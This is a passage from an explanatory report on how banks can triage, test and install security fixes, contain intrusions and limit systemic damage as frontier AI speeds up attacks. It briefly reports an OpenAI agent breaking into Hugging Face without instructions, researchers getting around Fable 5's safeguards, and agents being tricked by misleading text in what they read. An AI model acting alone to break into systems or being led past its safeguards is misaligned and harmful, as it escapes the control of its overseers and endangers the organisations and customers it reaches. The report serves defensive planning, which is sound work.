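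| Fix 300 a month, urgent ones first, with perfect triage | 0 |

The imperfect triage marks about 171 findings a month as urgent, which is well within the bank's capacity. The bank would have to fix 720 flaws a month to do as well by picking them at random. Better triage, even with many mistakes, therefore helps more than doubling the repair teams would.

The 2% assumption is not extreme. In 2025, people published about 4,000 flaws a month, and CISA added an average of 20 a month to its catalogue of exploited ones, or 0.5%. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic, also about 0.5%. Both figures are probably undercounts and could rise if AI makes the remaining flaws easier to exploit.

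If each assessment takes two hours, triaging 800 findings a month takes 1,600 hours, or about ten people working full time. The bank also can't simply trust the severity labels that come with AI findings. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high, while maintainers put the share at 51.3%. In the illustration, 732 findings a month would be urgent under Claude's ratings and about 410 under the maintainers'. Both exceed the 300 that the bank can fix, so it would still have to choose which urgent findings to fix first.

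Several firms told the FCA that, because AI models can combine minor flaws, they increasingly judged whole routes of attack by the disruption they could cause instead of relying on each flaw's rating. FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information on threats, advises banks to clear their backlog of known flaws before more findings arrive, starting with internet-facing systems. It also advises them to end long-standing exceptions for flaws that already have a patch.

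Moody's has some evidence that old, unpatched flaws matter more than average repair speed. Sectors where more organisations left listed flaws open for at least 45 days had more cyber incidents over the next two years. A sector's average repair speed had no clear relationship to its incidents. This is only a correlation between sectors, and organisations that neglect patches probably neglect other defences too. But a bank could cut its median repair time from 69 days to 30 by patching easy machines sooner, and still be open to attack through an old server that it has intended to replace for years.

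## What can a bank do when a fix cannot arrive in time?

A bank can often avoid going without a fix by installing it sooner. In the web server example, the bank had a tested and approved patch on 30 March but waited six days for a maintenance window, and criminals broke in on 2 April. *When machines attack* reports that the IIF advises banks to avoid such waits by patching outside the usual windows and accepting some planned downtime.

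If the bank had taken its site down for an hour on 30 March and patched the internet-facing servers first, it would probably have fixed the flaw in time. But customers couldn't have logged in during that hour, and the bank would have had to explain why. Managers who are judged on outages but not on late patches will wait for the scheduled maintenance window, so the advice works only if boards and supervisors tolerate some planned outages.

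Somebody also needs the authority to order the interruption. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), run jointly by the Bank of England and the British banking industry, advises firms to agree procedures for emergency repairs in advance, according to Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026). It also wants each firm's formal statement of acceptable risks to cover the trade-off between repairing quickly and keeping services running. Otherwise staff may spend the first hours after an urgent patch is released looking for someone who can approve a shutdown.

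The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Frontier artificial intelligence* recommends more frequent patch and outage windows and shorter tests before each patch, which means accepting that more patches will go wrong. American officials face the same choice. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted a State Department official who said the intensity of patching and alerts meant accepting "a little more risk" than before. Another official, speaking about patching that interrupts work, said, "We can't afford the downtime."

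Banks can save some time without testing less. They can automate tests, for instance by recording an ordinary day's logins and payments, replaying them on a patched copy of the system and comparing the results. They can release a patch in stages, starting with a few machines and continuing only if those keep working. They can also keep the old version ready to return to if the new one fails. But automated tests find only the kinds of fault they cover, and returning to the old version can itself cause an outage.

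### When the update does the damage

In June 2012 the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) group upgraded the software that processed overnight updates to customers' accounts. Its IT staff noticed problems and uninstalled the upgrade without first testing what would happen. The FCA found that the upgraded software was incompatible with the previous version. More than 6.5 million people, about a tenth of the British population, had trouble using their accounts. Some couldn't pay their mortgages on time, some had no cash while abroad, and some employers couldn't pay their staff.

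Most systems at RBS and its subsidiary NatWest were disrupted until 26 June, and most at Ulster Bank until 10 July, according to the FCA's formal notice. The FCA fined the three banks £42 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of British banks, fined them another £14 million.

The best-known faulty update came from CrowdStrike, whose Falcon program monitors computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out new detection settings that crashed Windows machines. It withdrew them after 78 minutes, but by then they had disabled millions of devices, as The Hacker News (2024) reported. Withdrawing the settings protected computers that had not yet received them but did not fix those that had already crashed.

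CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains why the company's usual precautions failed. CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection settings went out by a faster route so that the company could respond to new threats. An automated checker was supposed to catch errors in them, but a bug in the checker let the faulty file through. CrowdStrike had also relied on a March stress test and on earlier releases that had worked. It promised to send future settings to a small group of machines first, test rollback and give customers more control over when they receive updates.

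These cases show how much damage a change can do when it reaches every customer at once or when nobody has tested how to undo it. They don't show how often hurried patches fail, because neither company was rushing to close a newly found flaw. An outage need not be a disaster, though, and the FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* found minimal harm to consumers at the firms the FCA regulates. Firms that had mapped the systems behind their most important services could restore those services first.

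### How long should a bank test?

Suppose, for illustration, that a patch has a 2% chance of causing a £10 million outage if the bank installs it at once, and that three days of testing reduce that chance to 0.2%. Suppose also that a breach would cost £50 million and that the chance of a successful attack through the flaw is *p* on each day the bank waits.

expected saving from testing = (2% − 0.2%) × £10 million = £180,000

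expected cost of waiting = 3 × *p* × £50 million = £150 million × *p*

Patching at once is better than testing for three days if *p* is above 0.12%, or about one in 830, and worse if *p* is below that. Adding the three daily chances is slightly inexact, but the error is negligible when the chances are this small.

A bank also has options in between. It could test the patch for one day. Suppose this catches most faults and reduces the chance of an outage to 0.6%. Or it could install the patch on 1% of its machines, wait an hour and then install it on the rest. Suppose this trial catches half of all faults, and that a fault it catches does only 1% of the usual damage. The table shows the total expected loss from outages and attacks.

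| When the bank installs the patch | Daily chance of attack 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, everywhere | £200,000 | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| After a one-hour trial | £101,000 | £103,000 | £122,000 |
| After one day of testing | £65,000 | £110,000 | £560,000 |
| After three days of testing | £35,000 | £170,000 | about £1.5 million |

Installing the patch everywhere at once is never the cheapest choice here. It would be cheaper than the one-hour trial only if the daily chance of attack were above about 4.8%. A short trial takes little time and can prevent most of the damage from a fault that appears quickly, such as the CrowdStrike crash. It would be much less useful for software that runs overnight, like RBS's, because an hour's trial in the afternoon might reveal nothing.

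The right choice also depends on whether the bank knows that attackers are using the flaw. In the earlier illustration, attackers exploited 14 of the 1,000 flaws that affected a bank. Suppose that if attackers are using a flaw somewhere, there is a one in 20 chance that they will break into this bank through it during the three days of testing. For a typical flaw, the daily chance of a break-in is then about 0.02%, and three days of testing is best. If the bank knows that attackers are using the flaw elsewhere, the daily chance is about 1.7%, and the one-hour trial is best.

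Patching early becomes more valuable as attackers build exploits faster. When they needed three weeks to build one, testing a patch for three days added almost no risk, but if they need only an hour, the bank is at risk for nearly all of that time.

The same arithmetic supports the IIF's advice. If the daily chance of attack is 0.1%, waiting six days for a maintenance window adds £300,000 to the expected loss. A planned one-hour interruption is worthwhile if it costs less than that. No bank knows these probabilities exactly, but a rough estimate is still useful. If a small error changes which choice looks cheaper, the two cost almost the same, so choosing the wrong one does little harm.

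### When there is nothing to install

Faster patching can't stop an attack through a zero-day, because no patch exists yet. In the web server example, the maker took from 1 March to 20 March to produce one. A criminal who found the same flaw on 5 March would have had 15 days to use it, even against a bank that installed every patch within an hour. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations to assume that AI-driven attacks may move much faster than software makers can publish fixes.

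A bank that can't patch a flaw in time has to rely on compensating controls, which lower the risk while the flaw remains. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, from Canada's bank supervisor OSFI, recommends dividing networks and restricting access when immediate patching isn't feasible. The same measures can also protect old systems that will never get a patch. NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* recommends compensating controls and extra monitoring for systems that can't meet security requirements, until their owners replace them.

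A bank that knows where the flaw is can try to block that particular way in. If only the attacker knows about the flaw, the bank has to depend on general protections already in place.

### Blocking the way in

The surest way to keep outsiders from reaching a flaw is to disconnect the affected system from the internet. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security points out that not every connection is necessary. A bank may find that a test server or an administrator's login page is needlessly exposed to the internet. Disconnecting it prevents direct attacks from outside, even through flaws the bank doesn't know about.

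The bank can't disconnect its online banking site without closing the service. Disconnection also fails if the bank forgets to disconnect a second copy of the server, or if an intruder is already inside the network and can reach the system from an employee's computer.

If the flaw is in a feature that customers can do without, the bank can turn it off. Suppose the flaw is in the part of the web server that redirects old page addresses to new ones. With that part off, some customers' bookmarks stop working, but customers can still log in and make payments. The bank has to know which part contains the flaw, though, and attackers may learn this from the same notice the bank does.

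Turning something off can also have unexpected effects. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, was strengthening its protection against a serious flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. Its engineers turned off an internal testing tool that was hindering this work. This triggered an error that had been in the code for years, and some customers' sites stopped working. According to Cloudflare (2025), the outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic it serves.

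Cloudflare was releasing its main change gradually, but the instruction to turn off the tool went to every server within seconds. A bank should therefore test its compensating controls and release them gradually, as it would a patch.

Filtering lets the bank keep the vulnerable feature running. A web application firewall checks requests before they reach the server and rejects ones that look like attacks. In the example, it could refuse any page address longer than 2,000 characters. Cloudflare had already set up a filter for the React flaw on 3 December that automatically covered all its customers. But Cloudflare (2025) said the filter worked only for traffic that passed through the firewall, so an attacker could avoid it by reaching a server another way.

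Filters also have to recognise the attack. Cloudflare's firewall had been inspecting 128 kilobytes of each request's contents, and the company was raising that to one megabyte because the affected websites could accept requests of that size. Otherwise, an attacker might have hidden the harmful part outside the inspected portion. AI can make such evasion easier, since a model can alter a blocked request and keep trying. A filter broad enough to stop every variation might also block genuine customers.

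Even an imperfect filter gives the bank more time to test. Without a filter, patching immediately is better than testing for three days once the daily chance of an attempted attack exceeds 0.12%. If a filter stops 80% of attacks, that threshold rises to 0.6%.

### Limiting what an intruder can reach

To keep most of its systems out of reach of an attacker who gets through these controls, the bank can divide its network into zones and allow only necessary traffic between them. In the example, the web server may send balance requests to one system but can't connect to the payment system, staff computers or backups.

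The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends that organisations dividing their networks start with their most valuable systems. It advises separating the systems where developers write software from those that serve customers, and restricting suppliers' remote access. Dividing the network doesn't require knowing what the flaw is, so it can also help against a zero-day.

The permitted connections are the weak point. The web server has to reach customers' balances, and an intruder can send requests along the same route. Over the years, staff may open extra connections for urgent projects and never close them, until the network is divided only on paper.

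Restricting privileges limits what an intruder can do through a connection that has to stay open. The web server's account might be able to read one customer's balance after a valid login, but not download the whole customer database or change a payment. Under a "zero trust" approach, systems check users, devices and programs each time they request access, even from inside the network.

Limits on privileges fail if the attacker steals an administrator's password or uses another flaw to gain wider privileges. Multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, helps against a stolen password but not against another flaw. Some old banking programs work only with broad privileges, so the bank may have to put each one in its own small network zone until it can be replaced.

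### Catching the intruder and recovering

Monitoring may let the bank stop an attack that began with an unknown flaw. Traditional tools look for signatures, or patterns from earlier attacks, which a new exploit may not match. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends looking for unusual behaviour instead. For example, a web server that suddenly lists every user account is worth investigating, whichever flaw the intruder used.

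The bank then has to isolate the machine before the intruder moves to others. This breakout time averages 29 minutes, so an analyst who sees the alert an hour later may be too late. CMORG suggests that firms explore automating the first steps of their response.

Automatic isolation can cause outages too. Suppose a bank has 10,000 machines and its monitoring wrongly flags one in 1,000 each day. It would disconnect ten uncompromised machines a day. That may be tolerable for office laptops, which staff can reconnect after a check, but not for payment servers. A bank could isolate laptops automatically and ask a person to decide about payment servers, though this would slow the response where an intruder could do the most harm.

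Better detection can still make a large difference because an intruder usually has to take many steps. In the earlier illustration of a 32-step attack, a 5% chance of stopping the intruder at each step let about 19% of attacks through, and raising that chance to 10% would let through only about 3%. Detection works less well against an intruder who uses a stolen password and ordinary administrative tools, because they look much like a member of staff.

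If an attacker destroys data or makes systems unusable, the bank needs backups that the attacker could not reach. A copy on the same network, protected by the same administrator password, may be lost with the original. According to The Record, the Financial Stability Board's August letter stressed being able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on empty machines.

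Restoring a server from an old copy can also bring back the intruder's tools. The median intruder in Mandiant's data went undetected for 14 days, so a week-old copy may contain them. The bank may have to reinstall the programs from clean originals and restore only the customer data. It also has to fix or block the original flaw before reconnecting the server, or the intruder can return.

Backups can't undo the theft of information, and they don't include anything recorded after the last copy. If a bank copies its payment records every hour and handles 20,000 payments an hour, it may have to reconstruct up to 20,000 of them from other banks' records. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says operators of critical infrastructure may need to prepare for long periods without outside connections. A bank could continue some internal work during that time, but it couldn't exchange payments with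 other banks as usual.

### What AI can do for the defence

Banks can use frontier models for much of this work. *A Mythos moment?* calls it essential for organisations to adopt them quickly to review code and fix flaws. The Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA have jointly advised firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can act about as fast as AI-driven attacks.

In one encouraging case, Hugging Face's AI agents analysed an incident in hours, a job that would have taken people days. In triage and repair, much depends on what the Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026) calls the harness, meaning the tools, workflows, controls and data that shape what a model does and how people use its results. The article, dated 2 September, summarises discussions in a forum where firms share their experience of frontier AI, and it sets no new supervisory requirements.

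For the web server, a harness might first give the model the program's code and a list of the systems that depend on it. One AI agent looks for flaws. Another tries to reproduce each suspected flaw on an isolated copy of the server and drops those it can't confirm. A specialist checks the rest and sends the real ones to the team that can fix them. Without the list of dependent systems, the model might find the same flaw but couldn't tell whether it affects customer payments or a staff lunch menu.

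The Bank of England describes vulnerability scanners in which specialised agents cross-check their findings before a person sees them. In the earlier illustration, a bank needed 1,600 hours a month to assess 800 findings. Suppose half of those findings are false, and a checking agent removes 80% of the false ones but also wrongly discards 5% of the real ones. Staff would then need 920 hours to assess the remaining 460 findings. The bank would save 680 hours but lose 20 real flaws a month, so it should occasionally check what the agent discards. Two agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistake.

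The model needs information about the bank's systems to do this well, and some of that information is sensitive. The Bank of England lists source code, security designs and details of the firm's technology among the useful inputs. It also warns of misuse if someone compromises a powerful model or its harness. An attacker who got into the harness might find a map of the bank's systems and a list of their unfixed flaws.

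Firms are therefore trying the models in isolated environments that resemble their live systems. Some also place a layer of software between their tools and the models, which makes it easier to switch models or suppliers. A non-US bank with such a layer could have switched to another, perhaps weaker, model when it lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

AI can also write fixes, but mainly where a bank has the source code and the right to change it. For software from a supplier, the bank usually has to wait for the supplier's patch. If AI helps suppliers produce patches sooner, banks will have more of them to install. Daniel Bechenea of the security company Pentest-Tools told ITPro that none of this progress helps organisations deploy the patches they receive any faster.

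Deloitte suggests using AI on that slower part of the process, to test patches and find conflicts before release. In the earlier illustration, testing took three days, and the bank should test first unless the daily chance of attack exceeded 0.12%. If AI could catch the same faults in six hours, that threshold would rise to 1.44%. But this is a consultancy's proposal, and Deloitte does not report having measured how much time it would save.

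Banks would benefit even more from measurements of how many AI-written repairs remove the flaw, how many break something else and how many introduce a new flaw. The Bank of England's article and the FCA's September review describe the conditions under which firms get good results from AI, but neither gives these rates. Success at finding flaws is a poor substitute for these rates, because a model can identify a flaw correctly and still repair it badly.

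### Should AI be allowed to make the changes?

Automated repair can lead to more serious faults even if AI makes mistakes no more often than human engineers. Suppose one repair in 1,000 causes a serious fault that nobody catches before release. A bank that makes 300 repairs a month can expect between three and four such faults a year. If AI lets it make 900 a month with the same error rate, it can expect almost 11. The extra repairs may be worthwhile, but only if the flaws they remove are dangerous enough to justify the added faults.

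An agent that installs its own repairs needs permission to change live systems, which makes it an attractive target. Anyone who takes control of it, or tricks it with misleading text in the material it reads, may be able to use those permissions. CMORG advises firms to govern AI on the assumption that it has privileged access, and to design agents to "fail safely" so that a fault in the agent doesn't leave a critical system half changed.

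The usual answer is to test every repair and have a person approve the risky ones. Firms told the FCA that they limit models' permissions and require human approval for higher-risk actions. The workload needn't be prohibitive. If each approval takes 20 minutes, 900 repairs a month would take 300 hours, or about two full-time staff. Keeping reviewers attentive may be harder, because someone who has just approved 200 good repairs in a row may not look closely at the next one.

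Approval also takes time, which the bank may not have if an intruder is already inside. One solution is to let an agent act alone on steps where a mistake would be small and easy to undo, such as disconnecting a laptop, and to require approval for changes to payments or customer records. The bank has to test beforehand that it can undo the action. In 2012, RBS's staff removed an upgrade because they thought this would make their systems safe again, but removing it locked customers out of their accounts.

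## How could one flaw disrupt the whole financial system?

A flaw in one program could disrupt the whole financial system if it kept several banks, or a payment system they all use, offline long enough for other institutions to run short of cash. Few technical failures get that far. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* distinguishes the initial failure from the weaknesses it exposes and the channels through which it spreads. Some of these weaknesses are confined to a single firm, while others are system-wide because firms depend on each other or on the same technology.

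### From an outage to a shortage of cash

Suppose ten banks use the same program to send payments, and an attacker exploits a flaw to shut it down at some of them. A failure at a cloud company that hosts the program would have the same effect. The affected banks still receive money but can't send any. On a normal day, each bank pays £1 billion to each of the other nine, so it sends £9 billion and receives £9 billion. Each bank also keeps £2 billion in reserve.

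| Banks that can't send | Missing receipts at each working bank | Position of each working bank | Total shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 billion | £1 billion of reserves left | none |
| 2 | £2 billion | no reserves left | none |
| 3 | £3 billion | £1 billion short | £7 billion |
| 5 | £5 billion | £3 billion short | £15 billion |

The banks can absorb two outages but not three. With three banks offline, the other seven owe them £21 billion that day, and any money they pay gets stuck there, though it isn't lost. The seven could protect themselves by withholding these payments, but then people and companies that bank with the three wouldn't receive their wages or their customers' payments.

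A long outage at one bank can do the same harm as a shorter one at several. If one bank is offline for three days, each of the others misses a total of £3 billion in incoming payments and runs short of cash on the third day.

Missed payments can also force sales of shares. When prices fall, a fund that has borrowed to buy shares may face a margin call, a demand for more cash at short notice. If its bank is offline, the fund may miss the deadline even though it has the money, and the lender may sell the shares. The sale pushes prices down and can set off more margin calls.

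Customers may also lose confidence, because someone whose banking app has stopped working can't tell whether the bank has a computer problem or has run out of money. The outage prevents many withdrawals, so a rush to take money out might start only when the service returns. The ESRB warns that even temporary disruptions could lead people to move their money if the disruptions happen repeatedly or at several institutions at once.

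### The same flaw at many banks

In June 2026, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* that the scale of attacks was a greater danger to financial stability than new kinds of attack. Banks share operating systems, cloud services and open-source code, and AI could let attackers find a flaw in one of these and use it against many institutions at almost the same time.

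Shared software can make a crisis more likely without making outages more common. If each of ten banks has an independent 1% chance of an outage in a given week, three or more will have outages in the same week about once every 8,800 weeks. If every outage instead comes from a flaw in a program they all use, all ten will be offline together about once every 100 weeks. Each bank's outage rate is the same in both cases, so a supervisor who examined the banks one at a time could miss the difference.

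AI adds to the danger by giving banks less time to warn each other. If ten banks use the same flawed program and a criminal group needs a week to adapt its attack to each one, the first victim can alert the other nine, and they may be able to patch or disconnect the program. If AI agents can attack all ten in an afternoon, the warning comes too late.

The IMF note's evidence that technical failures can spread consists of two outages: one in February 2025 at TARGET, the euro area's system for payments between banks, and one in 2023 at CHAPS, Britain's system for large payments. Adrian and colleagues say such outages show that operational disruption can spill into core markets. But neither outage was a cyber attack or caused a financial crisis.

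The warning's figures on speed are weaker. It relies on the Zero Day Clock, which may exaggerate the recent fall, and misstates CrowdStrike's 65% increase in breakout speed as a 65% cut in breakout time. The argument about scale depends on how many banks an attacker can hit before the first victim raises the alarm, which neither series measures.

### Who pays to find a shared flaw

*A Mythos moment?* gives an economic reason why shared flaws may go unnoticed. A bank that finds and reports a flaw in a widely used program helps every other user, but it alone pays for the search.

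Suppose 20 banks rely on the same open-source library. A thorough search of its code would cost £500,000 and save each bank an expected £100,000 in losses. The search would save the banks an expected £2 million together, but no single bank would spend £500,000 to save £100,000. If they split the bill, each pays £25,000 for the same saving. The bulletin therefore favours coordinating scans and sharing information.

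This is a standard argument in economics, and the bulletin doesn't measure how much banks search for flaws or how much searching would be enough. Its data show that people are finding more critical flaws, which is consistent with banks searching too little but isn't evidence that they do. The bulletin also notes that most bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, are reducing their payouts. That could discourage searching, or it could simply mean that AI has made flaws easier to find.

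By autumn the argument applied better to repairs than to discovery, because Project Glasswing was finding flaws faster than some maintainers could fix them. All 20 banks would benefit if somebody paid the library's volunteers to write and test patches, but each would rather another bank paid.

### The letter to the G20

Bailey (2026), who chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), treats cyber risk as one of several threats to an already fragile financial system in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. The letter also warns about government debt, private credit, high valuations of AI-related investments and the growing use of borrowed money in equity markets (FSB, 2026). Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, quotes the letter's warning that AI could undermine confidence across the system, "especially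 due to highly concentrated third-party service providers".

These problems could make each other worse. An investor without debts can wait a day for a late payment, but one who faces a margin call may have to sell assets at once. An outage could therefore do much more damage during a market fall than in a calm week.

The letter is two pages long, according to SiliconANGLE, and its main example comes from outside finance. *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the letter cites the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face. That incident is good evidence that an AI system can attack an organisation without instructions, but it doesn't show that such an attack would spread from one bank to another. When the letter came out, Martin noted that nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the flaws that software makers were disclosing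 in greater numbers.

The three arguments combine easily. The IMF note explains why one flaw could hit many banks, the BIS bulletin explains why it might not have been found beforehand, and Bailey's letter explains why markets might react badly to the news. None of them estimates how likely such a disruption is.

### Incidents that stopped short of a crisis

The ESRB acknowledges that most cyber incidents in finance have affected single institutions without harming the wider system. None of the incidents that reached further developed into a financial crisis.

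CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 affected the most organisations. The ESRB calls it the largest operational incident in history and cites estimates that it cost the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, more than $5 billion. Even so, the FCA found minimal harm to consumers at the British firms it regulates. The FSB's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* reports that a later failure at Google Cloud in London interrupted the app, card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals of the financial company Revolut. Several other financial institutions had problems at the same time, so one supplier's failure affected payments at more than one firm.

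The 2026 attacks in South Korea hit at least seven institutions. The attackers took customer data, but there were no early reports of missing money. RBS's failed upgrade in 2012 disrupted some accounts for weeks, but only at one banking group.

A crisis would probably require a long interruption, across many institutions, to a service that customers can't do without. These incidents have not combined all three features, but that is only partly reassuring because most of them were accidents. A hostile state could try to attack the least replaceable system on the day when an outage would do the most damage.

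### The ESRB's worst case

The ESRB's July report contains three invented scenarios. In the mildest, criminals rob small banks and crypto companies until customers move their money to bigger institutions. In the next, foreign intelligence services spy on large banks and central banks. The third is the only one in which core services break down, and it has five stages:

1. A hostile state obtains a working frontier model. Western intelligence expects the model to leak within months but wrongly concludes that the state will mainly use it against defence, energy and water companies.
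2. The state uses the model to find flaws in the EU's payment, clearing and settlement systems and to gain footholds there. It also prepares a disinformation campaign.
3. Operators of these systems notice some of the intrusions but miss the most sophisticated ones. EU institutions have no comparable model and no common way to share signs of such an attack.
4. The state fears exposure and attacks earlier than planned. The operators' backup arrangements can't absorb so many simultaneous failures, and the disinformation adds to public alarm.
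5. The state leaks the model to criminals and activists, who attack other parts of the financial system. The damage is severe and lasting.

The ESRB presents the scenarios "without any implied likelihood" and says they are meant to help discussion, not to predict events. The third scenario requires the state to get the model, intelligence agencies to misjudge the target, operators to miss the intruders, defenders to lack a similar model and the backups to fail. If each had an even chance and they were independent, all five would happen about 3% of the time. They aren't independent, since an attacker with a much better model than the defenders is also more likely to stay hidden, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

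The scenario describes the attack in more detail than its financial effects. It doesn't specify which payments fail, for how long, or which banks run out of cash. Readers therefore have to trust that the disruption becomes systemic, which has not happened in past incidents.

### Unequal access to defensive AI

A shared flaw does less harm if the banks that use the software can find and fix it before attackers exploit it, which large banks can do much more easily than small ones. The ESRB says that part of the cost of defence is fixed, including software licences, specialist staff and dealings with regulators. If a basic programme costs £3 million a year, it takes 0.03% of the revenue of a bank that earns £10 billion and 6% of the revenue of one that earns £50 million. The BIS bulletin adds that having AI tools isn't enough, citing research in which firms were most resilient when they also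 developed AI themselves, which few small banks can afford to do.

When a large bank finds a flaw in shared software, small banks benefit too, because the maker sends the patch to everyone. But attackers can also study the patch to learn how to exploit the flaw. If the large bank installs it in two days and a small bank needs 40, the discovery may protect the large bank but leave the small one exposed for more than a month to an attack that nobody knew how to carry out before.

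Adrian and colleagues expect a similar gap between countries. Banks in emerging and developing economies use much of the same global software as banks in rich ones, but they have fewer specialists and less money to defend it. They also rely more on small suppliers for custom-built programs, which often take longer to patch. However, AI may be less effective against custom-built systems.

European banks have more money and staff, but in the spring they lacked access to the best models. Payment Expert (2026) reported in May that JPMorganChase could use Mythos Preview while, as far as it knew, no institution based in Europe could. Anthropic had spent weeks in talks with European banks before the US government intervened, citing national security. Startmag reported that the European Central Bank acknowledged euro area banks did not have the model. AI companies later gave some EU institutions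 access, though not in every member state, according to the ESRB. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026) reported that in November the central bank still saw unequal access as a risk, even for banks with strong security.

### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not explain the security concern in detail.

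Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone, including American banks. The BIS paper's timeline omits this and refers only to non-US citizens. But some American users got a model back sooner than foreign users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, when Anthropic announced that it had restored both models. The day before, it was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for foreign partners.

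Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic said weaker models on the market could find the same flaws, but it had a commercial interest in saying so. The dispute was unrelated to banks.

The order probably did banks little direct harm. Three days is too short for a bank to build its defences around a new model, and Anthropic's older models remained available. A similar order could do more damage once a bank depends on the model every day. In the earlier illustration, an AI agent that filtered out false findings saved staff 680 hours a month. Losing it for 19 days would add about 430 hours of work, and the bank would have no time to find extra staff beforehand.

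A second supplier may not help if the same government can restrict both. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. When the British government, a US ally, asked for an exemption from the Anthropic order, the White House replied that there was "zero chance" (The Next Web, 2026).

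Criminals who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever a government decides. A bank can also keep a private copy, which would be a sensible backup even if it is weaker than the model the bank normally uses.

### What would contain the damage

Most technical failures would probably fall well short of a crisis, because there are several ways to keep money moving. Customers can pay with cash or another bank's card. A bank can switch to a backup system or process its most important payments by hand. A central bank can lend to sound banks that are short of cash. In the illustration with three banks offline, loans of £7 billion would cover the whole shortage, and the borrowers could repay them once the three banks resumed sending payments.

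Past incidents and some official analysis support this view. Adrian and colleagues accept that many existing countermeasures remain useful against AI, though they want banks to strengthen them.

An alternative service helps only if it doesn't share the fault. Having cards from two banks doesn't help a customer if both banks rely on the same failed cloud service. According to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), payment and settlement systems are particularly vulnerable because they are harder to replace than an individual bank.

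Processing payments by hand is slow. If a bank handles 20,000 payments an hour and a clerk can process 20, it would need 1,000 clerks to keep up. Ten clerks could process the 200 largest payments each hour, which might be enough to stop other banks running short of cash but would leave most households waiting for their money.

Central banks also need working payment systems to lend easily, and the TARGET and CHAPS outages affected systems that central banks run themselves. Adrian and colleagues therefore want central banks to plan for cyber attacks when they prepare to provide cash in a crisis.

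A loan also can't restore lost records. Martin describes a worst case from Britain's National Risk Register in which an attack overwrites data on the hard drives of financial infrastructure. Restoring the systems could take years, and people might withdraw their money because they no longer trusted their account balances. A bank in that position couldn't prove what it owned or owed, so the central bank would struggle to judge whether the bank was sound enough to lend to.

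Most outages so far have lasted hours or days and left the records intact, and there is good reason to expect that outages like these can be contained. That expectation is much weaker if an attacker quietly alters account data for weeks, because the bank may copy the false balances into its backups every night.

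## What have supervisors asked banks to do?

Supervisors have told banks to fix flaws faster, but none is known to have set a repair deadline in hours or minutes. Voluntary British guidance comes closest, with some repairs expected to take hours. Most of what authorities have issued since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 restates banks' existing duties.

The documents differ more in legal force than in content. A regulator can fine a bank for breaking a law. A supervisor's letter creates no new law, but the supervisor can inspect the bank and enforce existing law if the bank's reply is poor. Some statements only remind banks of their duties, and industry guidance is voluntary. For most countries outside Europe, the table relies on the survey in *When machines attack*.

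| Authority | Date | Instrument | On patching | Does it bind banks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2022 and 2024 | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and its detailed rules | Scan critical systems weekly; set your own deadlines | Yes |
| European Central Bank | 7 July 2026 | Letter to chief executives | Patch faster; send a plan by 31 October | Supervisory demand that rests on DORA |
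| Hong Kong Monetary Authority | 2 June 2026 | Circular | Check that patching suits faster attacks | Supervisory expectation |
| Australia's securities regulator | 8 May 2026 | Open letter | Patch faster | No new rule |
| Japan's financial regulator and central bank | 22 May 2026 | Formal request | Take short-term measures | No new rule |
| New York's financial regulator | 21 May 2026 | Guidance | Reduce exposure to attack | Measures to consider |
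| Canada's bank supervisor | 2026 | Two bulletins | Restrict access if a patch must wait | No new rule |
| UK authorities and Treasury | 15 May 2026 | Joint statement | Repair more quickly and more often | No new duties |
| Germany's financial regulator | 12 May 2026 | President's remarks | Patch faster | No, but short inspections back them up |
| US government | June 2026 | Executive order | Coordinate repairs and patches | Voluntary for banks |
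| Singapore's central bank | 28 July 2026 | Taskforce with banks | Guidance to follow | No |
| UK industry group CMORG | June 2026 | Guidance | Repairs in days, sometimes hours | No |

### The EU's law and the ECB's letter

DORA has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and investment firms to withstand, respond to and recover from any disruption to their information technology, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. The rules on patching are in a supplementary regulation, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 10 Vulnerability and patch management* (2024).

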